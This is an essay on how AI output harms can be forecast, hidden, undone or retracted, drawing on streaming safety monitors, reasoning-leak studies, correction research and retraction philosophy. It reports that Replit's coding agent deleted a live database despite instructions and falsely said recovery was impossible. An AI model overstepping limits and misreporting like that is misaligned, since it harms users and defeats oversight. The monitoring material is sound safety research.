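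Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, built a monitor called StreamGuard that estimates where an answer is heading. If $x$ is the user's message, $y$ the text so far, $z$ a possible continuation and $O$ a safety judge's score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), StreamGuard tries to predict

$$V(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,O(x,\,y\,z)\,\big]$$

StreamGuard reads the beginning of an answer and estimates the average harmfulness of the ways it might continue. To create training examples, the researchers had four language models write four continuations each for a partial answer, then averaged the judge's scores for all 16. Once trained, StreamGuard estimates this average without writing any continuations. The monitors the researchers timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less than the 20 milliseconds per token of a model that writes 50 tokens a second.

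They compared it with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which learns to identify the point where an answer has already become unsafe. All the monitors in this table have 8 billion parameters. The first three columns of figures come from 813 unsafe answers, and the last comes from harmless answers worded like unsafe requests.

| Monitor | Stopped on time | Stopped late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
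| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, trained on the average continuation | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, trained on the worst continuation | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |

Forecasting the average caught more unsafe answers without causing more false alarms. Training on the worst continuation caught even more, but stopped 50% more harmless answers. The standard for catching an answer "on time" is generous, since the monitor has until the end of the first unsafe sentence. A monitor that stopped the answer only after the mother had read all of "You can have another baby" would count as on time. In 91% of the test cases, the unsafe sentence was the first one, so the test shows little about answers that start safely and become unsafe later.

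False alarms matter most when harmful answers are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful and a monitor wrongly stops 4.5% of the rest, it interrupts about 45 harmless answers for each harmful one. The rate should be lower for ordinary answers, since this test used deliberately confusing ones. But a reply to a woman who asks about pregnancy after a loss is the kind of harmless answer that resembles a hurtful one.

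### Does forecasting bring back forethought?

StreamGuard looks ahead and can stop an answer before anything objectionable appears. Its score closely resembles that of Rohatgi and colleagues' ideal process verifier, but it measures harm instead of quality. In principle, a system could use this score to steer the model as well as to stop it.

But the forecast is only as specific as the text so far. Suppose half the likely continuations of "You can have another" mention a baby and half suggest another talk with the hospital. If the judge scores the first kind 1 and the second 0, the forecast is 0.5. A monitor that stops the output at that point will be wrong half the time, and one that waits for the next word can't judge the phrase until that word has been generated. A buffer of a few tokens would let the monitor wait without exposing the phrase, so for short phrases a small buffer helps more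 than a better forecast.

StreamGuard also makes its forecast from outside the model that is writing. Kavumba and colleagues used continuations by versions of Llama and Qwen, and a different model might finish the same sentence with more tact or less. The writing model may already have planned its next words, as Claude had planned "rabbit", but StreamGuard has access only to the text. Because it was trained using a safety judge, it forecasts danger but not whether the text will hurt someone's feelings.

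Forecasting therefore restores the ability to foresee trouble, which is one part of thinking ahead. It does not determine what to say instead. If a reply stops after "I'm so sorry about your son" because the next sentence looked risky, the mother still has no answer to her worry about work. To give her one, the system would also have to discard the draft before release and have the model try another approach.

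### When the reasoning is on display

A model's reasoning counts as forethought only if users don't see it. *ReasoningShield* (2025) noted that almost all reasoning models at the time showed users their full reasoning, and found that existing moderation tools had difficulty detecting risks in it. Harmful passages are easier to overlook in reasoning than in an answer because reasoning is longer and full of false starts and contradictions.

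The reasoning also tends to be less safe than the answer. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave 15 reasoning models about 41,000 prompts each, taken mostly from collections of harmful requests. Two language models scored the reasoning and the answer separately on 20 safety principles, from 1 for no concern to 5 for a severe violation. In every model, the reasoning had a worse average score than the answer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also cites earlier research in which the reasoning was less safe than the final answer.

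The average differences in *Chain of Risk* were at most 0.028 points on the five-point scale, because most replies had little wrong with them at either stage. The serious cases are what the researchers call leaks, where the reasoning contains a severe violation but the answer does not. In one, a model's reasoning went through the practical considerations of poisoning someone before the model refused to help.

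Leaks of personal information are easier to count. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave models invented personal records and told them not to reveal one person's data to another. Depending on the model, protected data appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 3–49% of complete replies. With reasoning switched on, the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked data fell from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies exposed data in the reasoning, the answer or both.

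So reasoning can improve the answer and still increase the amount of personal data that leaks. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. The figures come from requests designed to extract the data, so ordinary users would presumably see fewer leaks.

For the bereaved mother, visible reasoning could defeat the purpose of thinking first. If the model considers the sentence about another baby and rejects it, she can still read it by opening the reasoning panel. Seeing that the model rejected it may soften the effect, but a considerate friend would have kept the deliberation private.

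A developer can hide the reasoning, show a checked summary, or hold the reasoning back until a monitor has read it. Each of these makes it harder for users to see how the model reached its answer. Training a model never to mention a bad option would be riskier, because the model may need to consider that option in order to reject it.

### Actions and undo

An action can affect people who never see the conversation. Suppose the mother asks an assistant to help her write to her employer, and the assistant sends a resignation letter that she only wanted to look at. Deleting the letter from the chat would not remove the copy in her manager's inbox.

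A tool call is still a draft until another program carries it out. OpenAI's voice software lets a developer require the user's approval before a tool runs. If the user refuses, the software can pass the reason back to the model. The developer can also have a second model examine a request, such as one for a refund, before anything happens. For some tools, the user can approve all later calls in a session at once, which saves time but lets those calls run before the user has seen them.

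Approval works badly if people cannot tell what an action will do. *GoEX* (Patil and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for software to run language models' actions, argues that people often find it easier to judge an action by its result than to inspect the code beforehand. The system therefore lets some actions go ahead and relies on being able to undo them and confine the damage.

Undo means keeping a way to restore the earlier state. Before changing a file, the software can save a copy. When it adds a calendar entry, it can record the command that deletes it. A database can group several changes into a transaction and make none of them permanent until someone confirms the result. Damage confinement is for actions that can't be reliably undone. It limits what the model can do, for example by letting it read messages but not send them.

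An incident at the software company Replit shows why both are useful. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his company's live database after he had told it to make no changes. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried a rollback and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

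The instruction not to change anything was a kind of forethought, but it worked only if the agent obeyed. The rollback undid the damage by recovering the data, even though the agent had wrongly judged that it couldn't. Separate databases limit the damage because an agent with access only to a test copy cannot delete the real database, however badly it reasons.

Undoing a change to a computer system doesn't reverse the effects the change has already had outside it. If a customer had tried to use Lemkin's service while the data was missing, the rollback would not have given back the time they lost. Messages are even harder to undo because the recipient may already have read them or acted on them. The "undo send" button in many email programs works only because the program holds the message in a buffer for a few seconds before sending it.

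A developer can match the safeguard to the action. An assistant could search the mother's calendar without asking and add an entry that she can delete later. It should save the letter to her employer as a draft and wait for her to send it, because once her manager has read it, she can only write again and explain.

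## What listeners retain after a correction

Once the mother's manager has read the resignation letter, a second letter withdrawing it prevents the harm only if the manager stops relying on the first. Psychologists have studied this problem by comparing people who receive a mistake and then a correction with people who never receive the mistake. Their experiments measure understanding, belief and judgement, but not whether a remark still hurts.

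### Words replaced in mid-sentence

When Ken changed "the bell" to "the doorbell", his listeners had to work out which word to drop. In *Lingering effects of disfluent material on comprehension of garden path sentences*, Lau and Ferreira (2005) tested whether listeners drop a replaced word completely.

They used sentences that tend to mislead people at first, such as "The little girl selected for the role celebrated with her parents and friends." Listeners usually assume that the girl selected something, then have to reconsider when it turns out that somebody selected her. Replacing "selected" with "chosen" avoids the problem, because "the little girl chosen for the role" can only mean that somebody chose her.

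In the first experiment, 42 students listened to sentences in which the speaker replaced the verb. One version began "The little girl chosen, uh, selected for the role" and another began "The little girl picked, uh, selected for the role". The corrected sentences are identical, so the first verb should make no difference if listeners discard it. The students judged whether each sentence was grammatical and were told not to count a corrected slip as an error. They accepted the sentence slightly more often after "chosen". The difference may have been small because they accepted about 90% of the test sentences anyway.

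In the second experiment, a verb that suggested the wrong reading made correct sentences seem wrong more often, even though the speaker had already replaced it. Another 25 students had no trouble with "The little girl selected the right answer", but they judged such sentences grammatical 13% less often when the speaker began with "chosen, uh, selected" than with "picked, uh, selected".

Lau and Ferreira suggest that listeners lay the new word over the structure they built for the old one, without removing that structure. They could not rule out the simpler explanation that some students misremembered the sentence as containing "chosen" when they judged it. In either case, the old word affected the answer. But the speaker was reading scripted slips, and people seldom swap one verb for another in real conversation. The two verbs also meant nearly the same thing, so the experiments show that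 the old word's grammar can linger after a correction, but they don't show whether its meaning does too.

How much of the wrong word people hear also matters. Lau and Ferreira describe an earlier experiment by Brennan and Schober in which listeners followed spoken instructions to select objects. The listeners recovered more easily from "Move to the yel- purple square" than from "Move to the yellow- purple square". Cutting a word off therefore helps somewhat, even if the listener can guess the rest. Listeners also responded faster when there was a longer gap between the wrong word and the right one.

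Listeners can also use a rejected word. In *Prediction in the Processing of Repair Disfluencies*, Lowder and Ferreira (2016) tracked people's eye movements as they listened to sentences such as "the chef reached for some salt uh I mean some ketchup". The screen showed salt, ketchup, pepper and milk. The speaker never mentioned pepper, but it is the obvious replacement for salt. If listeners were predicting the correction, they should have looked at the pepper before hearing "ketchup".

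Lowder and Ferreira tested whether listeners predict a correction before they hear it. They compared "salt uh I mean" with "salt and also", since hearing "salt" might make anyone think of pepper. In the first experiment, with 28 students, the odds of looking at the pepper were nearly four times as high during "uh I mean" as during "and also". But "uh I mean" lasted about 0.4 seconds longer, which gave people more time to look around. A second experiment, with 28 other students, made the two phrases about equally long, and the odds were still about twice as high during "uh I mean".

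The second experiment also included the wording "not some salt but rather some ketchup". Listeners looked at the pepper sooner with this wording, because "not" comes before "salt", but the pattern was otherwise similar. Lowder and Ferreira propose that people take "salt uh I mean" as "not salt" and start thinking of alternatives.

Guessing the corrected word should help listeners follow a correction when they guess right. In some extra sentences, the speaker did say the likely word, as in "a pack of gum uh I mean mints", and listeners were already turning to the right picture before they heard it. The researchers measured only where people looked, so the benefit to understanding is an inference. A wrong guess may also hinder listeners slightly, since they were still more likely to look at the pepper after the speaker had said "ketchup".

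Remembering the rejected word is part of how a repair works, because a listener who forgot "salt" at once would have a harder time guessing what was coming next.

### Why people keep using corrected facts

In the standard experiment on corrected facts, people read a story about an event such as a warehouse fire. They read that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials there, and later read a correction withdrawing that claim. When researchers then ask questions such as why the fire spread so quickly, people often still mention the flammable materials. Psychologists use the term continued influence when information keeps affecting a person's reasoning after it has been corrected.

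Measuring the effect properly takes three groups. Let $b_0$ be the average reliance on the false claim among people who never saw it, $b_m$ the average among people who saw it without a correction, and $b_c$ the average among people who saw both. Then

$$\text{correction effect}=b_m-b_c,\qquad \text{persistence effect}=b_c-b_0$$

If the three averages are 20, 60 and 30 on a scale of 100, the correction has removed 30 of the 40 points of false belief and left 10.

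Some corrections come close to erasing a false claim's influence. One experiment in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* divided 166 people into three groups and asked them closed questions about a story. People who had read the false claim and its correction relied on the claim no more than people who had read only the correction. But with about 55 people per group, the researchers could have missed a small difference.

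Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, corrections did not entirely remove the effect of misinformation ($r=-0.05$, $p=0.045$). The remaining effect was only just statistically significant and was small, equivalent to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. Some kinds of correction worked much better than others.

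A common explanation for continued influence is that people build a mental model of what happened. If a correction rules out flammable materials as the cause of a fire, it leaves a gap in their model where the cause was. People may prefer a complete story that is partly false to a true but incomplete one. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) note in *Did he or didn't he?* that supplying another cause, such as arson, can fill the gap and eliminate the effect.

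*Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* compared corrections that did and did not offer an alternative, and corrections that named the false claim or referred to it only vaguely. The researchers scored how much people relied on the false claim in their answers:

| Correction | Reduction in average score, compared with no correction |
|---|---|
| Direct, with an alternative | 2.53 |
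| Direct, without an alternative | 1.92 |
| Vague, with an alternative | 2.51 |
| Vague, without an alternative | None |

A vague correction worked about as well as a direct one when it offered an alternative, but had no effect without one. A chatbot that ends a long answer with "Some of the above may be inaccurate" is giving a vague correction with no alternative.

Explaining how a mistake came about seems to help less than giving the right information. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) compared telling people only that information was false with also attributing it to deliberate deception or an honest error. They found no evidence that either explanation made a correction more effective. When a chatbot gets a date wrong, giving the right date probably matters more than explaining the error.

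### Who makes the correction, and when

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation. In conversation, people prefer to let speakers correct themselves, and this finding suggests that the habit also helps listeners believe the correction. Walter and Tukachinsky were comparing different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the result.

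Corrections also worked better when they were coherent and fitted the audience's view of the world. They worked less well if people had encountered the false claim several times, if it came from a credible source, or if the correction was delayed. The effect of delay suggests that a system's correction will work better if it comes immediately after the sentence it corrects than if it comes the next day.

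Findings about sources suggest two opposing effects when a chatbot corrects itself. The correction should be more persuasive because it comes from the source of the mistake, but a user who trusted the chatbot as an expert may find the original mistake harder to give up. In *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, people were more likely to believe a correction if its source had expertise and integrity. Users might see a chatbot that has just admitted a mistake as less expert, or as more honest.

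The studies that Walter and Tukachinsky combined predate ChatGPT, so applying them to chatbots is an extrapolation. A direct test would have a chatbot make the same mistake in many conversations and vary whether the chatbot, a human expert or nobody corrected it. It would also include people who never saw the mistake.

### The dispute over science misinformation

In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin published a meta-analysis of attempts to correct false claims about science, on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. The revised version, which fixes some coding mistakes in their data, covers 75 studies and 245 effects. It puts the average success of debunking at $d=0.11$, where $d$ is a difference in standard deviations. This average is not significantly different from zero (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26), and they concluded that the attempts were, on average, not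 successful.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this average combined effects measuring how much a correction reduced a false belief with effects measuring how much of the belief remained. Chan and Albarracin had counted the second kind as negative.

Simmons (2025) had made the same point in *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, with an analogy to dieting. Someone who wants to lose 10 pounds and loses 5 has succeeded by 5 pounds and fallen short by 5. Averaging +5 and −5 gives zero, but it would be absurd to say the diet had no effect.

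Some algebra shows how misleading the average can be. Suppose misinformation raises false belief by an amount $E$, and a correction removes a share $f$ of it. The correction effect is $fE$ and the persistence effect is $(1-f)E$. If a study reports both and we average them with the second counted as negative, the result is

$$\frac{fE-(1-f)E}{2}=E\left(f-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

This measure is zero when the correction removes half of the false belief. If the correction removes 40%, people believe the false claim less than before, but the result is negative, which Chan and Albarracin describe as a sign of backfiring.

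Simmons reanalysed the data, separating the two kinds of effect. Corrections reduced false belief by 0.48 standard deviations, and 0.39 standard deviations of false belief persisted. Simmons warns against citing either figure as the true average, because the studies differ so much and some of the effects may be invalid. The figures still show that the overall average was close to zero because two substantial effects cancelled out.

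Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended their method of combining correction and persistence effects in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. They wanted to know whether corrections outweigh misinformation, and for that purpose a correction that leaves as much false belief as it removes should score zero. By "debunking" they meant disproving a misconception, which is more than reducing belief in it. They were mainly interested in what makes corrections work better or worse, and combining the effects gave them more data on this because only 28% of the experiments measured both. Another 45% measured only correction, and 27% measured only persistence.

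These percentages also create a problem for the combined average, because it depends partly on how many researchers measured each effect. Simmons attributes the slightly positive result largely to the greater number of correction effects in the data. If more researchers had measured persistence, the average would have been lower even if corrections were just as effective.

Chan and Albarracin's other argument is about publication bias, the tendency of some results to go unpublished. The research on correction seems to be missing studies in which corrections failed, and the research on persistence seems to be missing studies in which little false belief remained. When Chan and Albarracin combined the two sets, the results looked more balanced. But two sets with gaps on opposite sides will tend to look balanced together, even though the missing studies are still missing. The bias is therefore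 a better reason to distrust both separate averages than to trust the combined one.

The two sides also disagree about how other researchers have read the 2023 paper. Butler and colleagues estimated that 18 of the 52 papers citing it (35%) used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect on science misinformation. Chan and Albarracin checked the same 52 papers and counted six.

Chan, Albarracin and their critics agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Chan and Albarracin say they never suggested that corrections had no effect, and they put the effect of correction by itself at 0.39. They agree with Butler and colleagues that corrections often reduce the effects of misinformation but rarely eliminate them. This conclusion holds despite the dispute, although publication bias makes it hard to say how large the reduction is. Chan and Albarracin also point out that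 a small drop in belief may not change what anyone does, which their critics' objection does not address.

### Accusations against people

Retracting an accusation may be easier than retracting an explanation. Mickelberg and colleagues ran three experiments, each with about 300 people in the United States. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them mundane, such as that he liked to sing in the car. One group also read an accusation against him, and a second group read the same accusation followed by a retraction, such as "John did NOT have an affair with his best friend's wife". A control group read a neutral statement in place of the accusation.

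Each experiment used a different accusation and included another statement consistent with it, such as that John and his wife had seen a marriage therapist. At the end, participants rated John's likeability on a seven-point scale.

| Accusation | Fall in likeability without a retraction | Fall in likeability after a retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | 0.74 | 0.15 (not significant) |
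| Kicked his dog hard in the head | 1.51 | 0.31 |
| Cut down his neighbours' tree | 0.69 | None |

After the retraction, only the story about the dog still had a significant effect, about a fifth of the original damage. The story about the affair also left about a fifth, but its original effect was half as large, so any lasting effect would have been harder to detect. When Mickelberg and colleagues combined the three experiments, the result was inconclusive. They suggest that the true effect may be very small or may occur only with some kinds of accusation.

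They also suggest why people might find it easier to give up an accusation than the cause of a fire. A fire must have a cause, while a person's behaviour can have many explanations. Participants could forget about the affair and still have a coherent picture of John.

An accusation may persist more after a correction if it fits what people already suspect. In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (2024), Mickelberg and colleagues had people read invented social media posts about fictional candidates. Even after an accusation was corrected, participants rated the accused candidate lower than candidates who had not been accused, both immediately and up to two days later. The paper also describes an earlier experiment on politicians by Thorson, in which a corrected accusation did lasting damage only when the politician belonged to the party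 the participant opposed.

These retractions all tell people that something did not happen. The bereaved mother's case is different because someone did tell her that she could have another baby, and an apology doesn't change that. When she judges that person, she has no reason to treat the remark like John's imaginary affair.

### Evidence that a jury must ignore

Courts sometimes have to keep jurors from using information that may be true. If police find a weapon in an illegal search of a house, a judge may rule that the jury cannot consider it. If the jurors have already heard about the weapon, the judge tells them to disregard it, but does not tell them that it never existed.

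Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it supported, and telling jurors to ignore it did not effectively eliminate this influence. Jurors may comply better if the judge gives a reason for the ruling. When lawyers challenged a piece of evidence and the judge then allowed it, the challenge drew attention to the evidence and gave it a significant effect on verdicts.

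The general finding is that jurors fail to disregard inadmissible evidence, but *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence* (Pickel, Karam and Warner, 2009) reports an exception. In two experiments, jurors ignored such evidence when it was neutral. The general finding is still at odds with legal practice. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) points out that appeals courts repeatedly accept an instruction to disregard as sufficient protection for a defendant's rights.

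The jury research may be a better guide to tactless remarks than the research on false claims. A speaker who says "Please forget I said that" after a true but hurtful remark is giving the same kind of instruction as the judge. By analogy, the speaker might do better to add a reason, for example that no other child could replace the mother's son. But the mother, unlike jurors, has no duty to try to forget.

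### Which corrections are good enough

The strictest test of a correction is whether people then think exactly as they would have without the mistake. Even an ordinary mid-sentence repair can fail this test, as it did with the students who heard "chosen, uh, selected". But Ken's listeners did not need to forget the word "bell". For most purposes, a correction is good enough if people can now find the right answer and rely on it.

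Simple facts are the easiest to correct. Suppose a chatbot tells the mother that her employer offers one week of bereavement leave, then immediately adds, "Correction: it's two weeks, not one." The correction is prompt and specific, it comes from the source of the mistake, and it gives her the right number. She may remember that the chatbot first said one week, but this should do little harm and may prompt her to check the policy.

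Explanations are harder to correct, especially when nobody knows the true one. Suppose the chatbot guesses that something in the cot caused her son's death, then withdraws the guess. If the doctors found no cause, the chatbot has no other explanation to offer. She could accept that the guess was baseless and still come back to it whenever she wonders why he died. In this case it would be far better to check the sentence before she sees it.

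A false claim about a person falls in between. If the chatbot wrongly says that her manager has refused leave to other bereaved parents, a clear retraction may restore her opinion of the manager. It is less likely to work if she already distrusted the manager, or if she has spent a week acting on the claim before the correction.

The remark about another baby may have left no false belief to correct. The mother probably already knew that she might have another child, and she will still know it after an apology. If the apology helps, it will be because the speaker no longer stands by the remark.

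## What a retraction can and cannot undo

A friend who regrets saying "You can have another baby" might tell the mother "I take that back" or "I'm sorry I said that." The first is a retraction, which takes back an earlier speech act (something a person does by speaking, such as promising or accusing) and cancels the commitments it created. The second is an apology, which concerns the harm the speaker did and who is to blame for it.

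### What words do and what they cause

The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished what people do in saying something from what they cause by saying it. Suppose a colleague tells the mother, "I'll cover your shifts next week." In saying this, he makes a promise, which obliges him to work the shifts and entitles her to complain if he doesn't. By saying it, he may also make her feel relieved. Austin called acts like promising illocutionary and acts like relieving someone perlocutionary.

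Caponetto, in *Actually, Scratch That!*, describes three ways of undoing a speech act:

- **Annulment** declares that the act never had any force. If a fake priest conducted a wedding, the couple were never married, even though everyone thought they were.
- **Retraction** ends the force of an act that was valid. In 2000 Al Gore conceded the US presidential election to George W. Bush, then withdrew the concession as the count in Florida tightened.
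- **Amendment** adjusts the act. A witness in the O. J. Simpson trial said that a woman had "clung" to him, then changed this to "she collapsed on me".

Many of the mid-sentence repairs that conversation analysts study are amendments in this sense. The speaker who changed "this year" to "this quarter" was still making a claim about the same people.

A retraction ends a commitment from then on, but cannot change the fact that the commitment was made. It also doesn't undo the effects the words have already had. If the colleague withdraws his offer and the mother accepts this, he no longer has to work the shifts, but she may already have stopped looking for anyone else. Withdrawing an angry accusation may calm the listener, but the retraction can succeed even if the listener stays angry.

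A lawyer can exploit this gap by asking a question they know the judge will make them withdraw, as Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nevermind*. The witness no longer has to answer, but the jury has heard the question.

Caponetto also sets conditions for a successful retraction. People can retract only their own speech acts, and only while those acts still have some force. An order that someone has already carried out cannot be retracted, and a greeting probably can't be either. The relevant audience must also recognise that the speaker is taking the words back, so by this test an app that silently deletes a sentence has not retracted it.

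Retracting a remark therefore involves admitting to having made it. In 2014 the *Irish Times* quoted Donald Trump comparing wind farms in Scotland to the Lockerbie bombing, and he later tweeted that he had never said it. Caponetto classes the tweet as a denial because Trump was trying to avoid responsibility for the remark, not withdraw it.

### Does the listener have to agree?

In an earlier paper, Caponetto wrote that a successful retraction should restore the commitments and permissions that existed before the original act. Kukla, in *The Ethics of Retraction*, objects that people who receive a marriage proposal that is then withdrawn are not back where they started. They may have invited guests, and their relationship has changed. In a later account, Caponetto avoids much of this objection by insisting that a retraction does not erase the past.

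Bussière-Caraes and colleagues worry instead that the speaker may not be able to retract alone. In one of their examples, Shannon bets Raymond sixpence that it will rain, and he accepts. She then sees the forecast and says, "Wait, I take that back!" Raymond replies, "Too late," and the bet stands. In another, a parent promises a daughter a pony, finds out what ponies cost and tries to withdraw the promise. The daughter can't make her parent buy the pony, but she can refuse to release the parent from it and later complain of a broken promise.

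They conclude that a retraction is a proposal to undo an earlier change, which the listener can accept or reject. They also explain how accepting it affects later parts of the conversation.

Let $C$ be the set of possibilities that both people consider open. Suppose a chatbot tells the mother that her leave form is due on Friday, which rules out every possibility outside the set $D$. It then tells her to attach a certificate, which rules out everything outside $E$. If she accepts both statements, the possibilities left are

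$$C\cap D\cap E$$

If the chatbot now retracts the date, going back to the moment before it gave the date would leave $C$, and she would lose the correct information about the certificate as well. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues propose going back to $C$ and then applying each later statement again, except those that depended on the retracted one. This leaves

$$C\cap E$$

She still knows about the certificate, but a plan to post the form on Thursday may no longer make sense. Working out what still holds takes effort. People are also more likely to resist a retraction when more depends on the original statement, so there is good reason to retract early.

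Kukla argues that retractions are more than proposals. If they were only proposals, someone who said "I retract that" would not yet be retracting anything. Some retractions also don't need the listener's agreement, such as withdrawing an invitation to one's home or consent to sex.

Bussière-Caraes and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a general cancels an order to attack without asking the soldiers. They reply that the general's authority over the conversation overrides the usual need for agreement, and that her orders need no agreement either. That explanation works for the general but not for consent, which a person can withdraw without having authority over anyone else.

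Kukla and Dan Steinberg argued in 2021 that a retraction has to undo the main commitment or permission that the original act created. The speaker must also convincingly stop acting as if still entitled to that act. Someone who retracts an order, for example, can't treat people as disobedient for ignoring it.

Kukla and Steinberg imagine a technology executive who says that women don't make good programmers, retracts the claim under pressure and continues to hire only men. They think the retraction fails, but Caponetto thinks it succeeds, because a reporter who later asked for evidence of the claim would be challenging something the executive no longer defends. She thinks the hiring shows that the executive was insincere in saying "I was wrong."

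Caponetto's version distinguishes whether the speaker still officially stands by a claim from whether the speaker has changed. Both matter to someone reading a correction. If a chatbot withdraws bad advice and repeats it ten minutes later, the user at least has good reason to doubt the withdrawal.

Part of the disagreement over whether a retraction needs the listener's acceptance comes from treating all speech acts alike. In *Review of: "The Ethics of Retraction"*, Corredor objects that Kukla does not clearly separate a listener's recognition of a retraction from their acceptance of it. Caponetto separates the two, requiring recognition in every case and acceptance only in some, such as ending a contract by agreement. Her view fits the examples best. A bet or a promise gives the listener a claim on the speaker, so it makes sense that the listener can refuse to give it up, but a false statement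 about a date gives the listener no comparable reason to hold the speaker to it.

### Remarks that are hard to reverse

Even if both people agree to drop a remark, it may continue to shape their conversation. The philosopher David Lewis compared conversation to baseball, in which the score determines what the players can do next. The score of a conversation is a rough record of what people take for granted and expect. Unlike a baseball score, it tends to adjust so that whatever someone says becomes acceptable. *Un-ringing the Bell* (Simpson, 2013) gives the example of someone bringing up soft cheeses in a discussion of Scottish independence. Unless somebody objects, cheese becomes a suitable subject.

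Lewis noticed that some changes are easier to make than to reverse. If someone says that Australia is flat, a listener can object that it isn't flat in the way polished steel is. Calling Australia flat is awkward after that, even though the looser use of the word was perfectly good.

The philosopher Mary Kate McGowan applied this to sexist remarks. In her example, a factory worker boasts crudely to a male colleague about sleeping with a woman, and the colleague smiles and asks whether she has a sister. Simpson's paper mainly defends McGowan's argument, though he thinks parts of it need more support.

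McGowan begins with Lewis's point that a remark can change what people may appropriately say next. Simpson agrees, but notes that this depends on people cooperating. In a hostile argument, someone who lets a remark pass may not have accepted it.

She then argues that the worker's boast makes it acceptable, in that place and for the time being, to degrade women. He needs no special authority because he draws on attitudes that are already widespread. She also holds that the effect extends from talk to action, since speech is one way people treat women as inferior. Simpson finds this plausible but wants evidence for it, such as a finding that people judge confident women more harshly after hearing women called insulting names.

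McGowan argues that removing a sexist assumption is much harder than introducing one, like trying to "unring a bell". This answers the objection that if anyone can easily introduce such an assumption without special authority, anyone should be able to remove it by objecting.

Simpson explains the difference in terms of associations. Suppose a blogger reports that a singer is transgender, and the report turns out to be baseless. Everyone who denies it mentions the singer and the rumour together, which strengthens the association. A speaker can bring an idea to mind with one sentence but can't reliably remove it with another. People usually have to change the subject, get distracted or let time pass before the idea fades.

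The evidence supports only part of this explanation. Simpson cites experiments in which a single slur or stereotype lowered people's opinion of someone in the group it targeted. He knew of no study comparing how easily people take up such attitudes with how easily they drop them.

He also points out that the same process could operate in remarks that oppress nobody, such as a joke about hiring "beanpoles". This is a problem for explaining oppression by the process alone, but it means the explanation may also apply to tactless remarks. Suppose the friend says, "I shouldn't have said you could have another baby. I only meant that you're young, and lots of people do." The friend is trying to take the remark back but keeps the conversation on future children. If Simpson is right, a brief retraction followed by a question about the son would be better than a long explanation.

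### What an apology adds

The sociologist Erving Goffman used the term "remedial exchanges" for the ways people deal with offences in everyday life. Offenders can give an account, for example by saying that they could not have known the consequences. They can also apologise, and Goffman described this as splitting oneself into a guilty part and a part that stands back and sides with the person offended. The third remedy, a request, comes before the possible offence. For example, asking a mother "Do you mind if I ask about your son?" gives her a chance to say no.

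*Apologies and Remorse in Organizations* argues that an apology acknowledges the value of what someone lost but does not make up for the loss. This fits the remark about another baby, which hurt partly because it seemed to treat the son as replaceable. "I take that back" withdraws the suggestion, while "I'm sorry. I spoke as if another child could make up for losing him" also acknowledges that he mattered.

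Kukla is less convinced that apologies repair much. They may make the injured person feel better, but it is unclear how accepting responsibility for harm undoes it. Bennett (2022) observes in *What Goes On When We Apologize?* that people who give and demand apologies seem to believe that apologies change the rights and responsibilities of those involved. The mother might reasonably think she should stop reproaching a friend who has properly apologised, even if she still feels hurt.

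Goffman expected larger offences to call for larger apologies. Heritage, Raymond and Drew examined this in *Constructing apologies* (2019), using more than 200 apologies, most of them from British and American telephone calls. The offences they discuss are mostly everyday lapses, such as being slow to come to the phone, so their findings apply only indirectly to insults.

An earlier statistical study by Heritage and Raymond found that people usually apologised for minor problems in a conversation with a bare "sorry", but did not consistently apologise at greater length for more serious offences. The 2019 paper suggests several reasons, including that someone who has already described the offence does not need to describe it again when apologising, and that a long apology for a slip of the tongue would hold up the conversation more than the slip did.

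Heritage and colleagues therefore studied how speakers adjust their apologies. When Giles replaces "promotion" with "concessionary payment", he adds only "sorry". Philip, who can't say whether some plants have arrived, seems to start saying "I'm sorry" but shortens it to "sorry to be a bit vague". Vera comes home to find that her neighbour Jenny has been looking after her visiting family. She says she is sorry Jenny had them all to deal with, and Jenny insists it was no trouble.

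People evidently try to match an apology to the offence, but the apology also affects how serious the offence seems. A chatbot that apologises at length for a wrong date may make a small mistake look large. If it uses the same "Sorry about that!" for the date and for the remark about another baby, it suggests the two are equally trivial.

### Five utterances compared

How much a retraction or an apology can do depends on what the words did and on what has happened since.

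| Utterance | Harm complete on release | What a retraction cancels | What an apology adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | Usually none | The speaker's claim that the date is right | Very little |
| Promise already relied on | None | The obligation, if the listener agrees | Acceptance of blame for letting the listener down |
| Insult or slur | The humiliation | The speaker's stated contempt | Acceptance that it was wrong |
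| Disclosed secret | The loss of secrecy | The speaker's assurance that it is true | Acknowledgement to the person betrayed |
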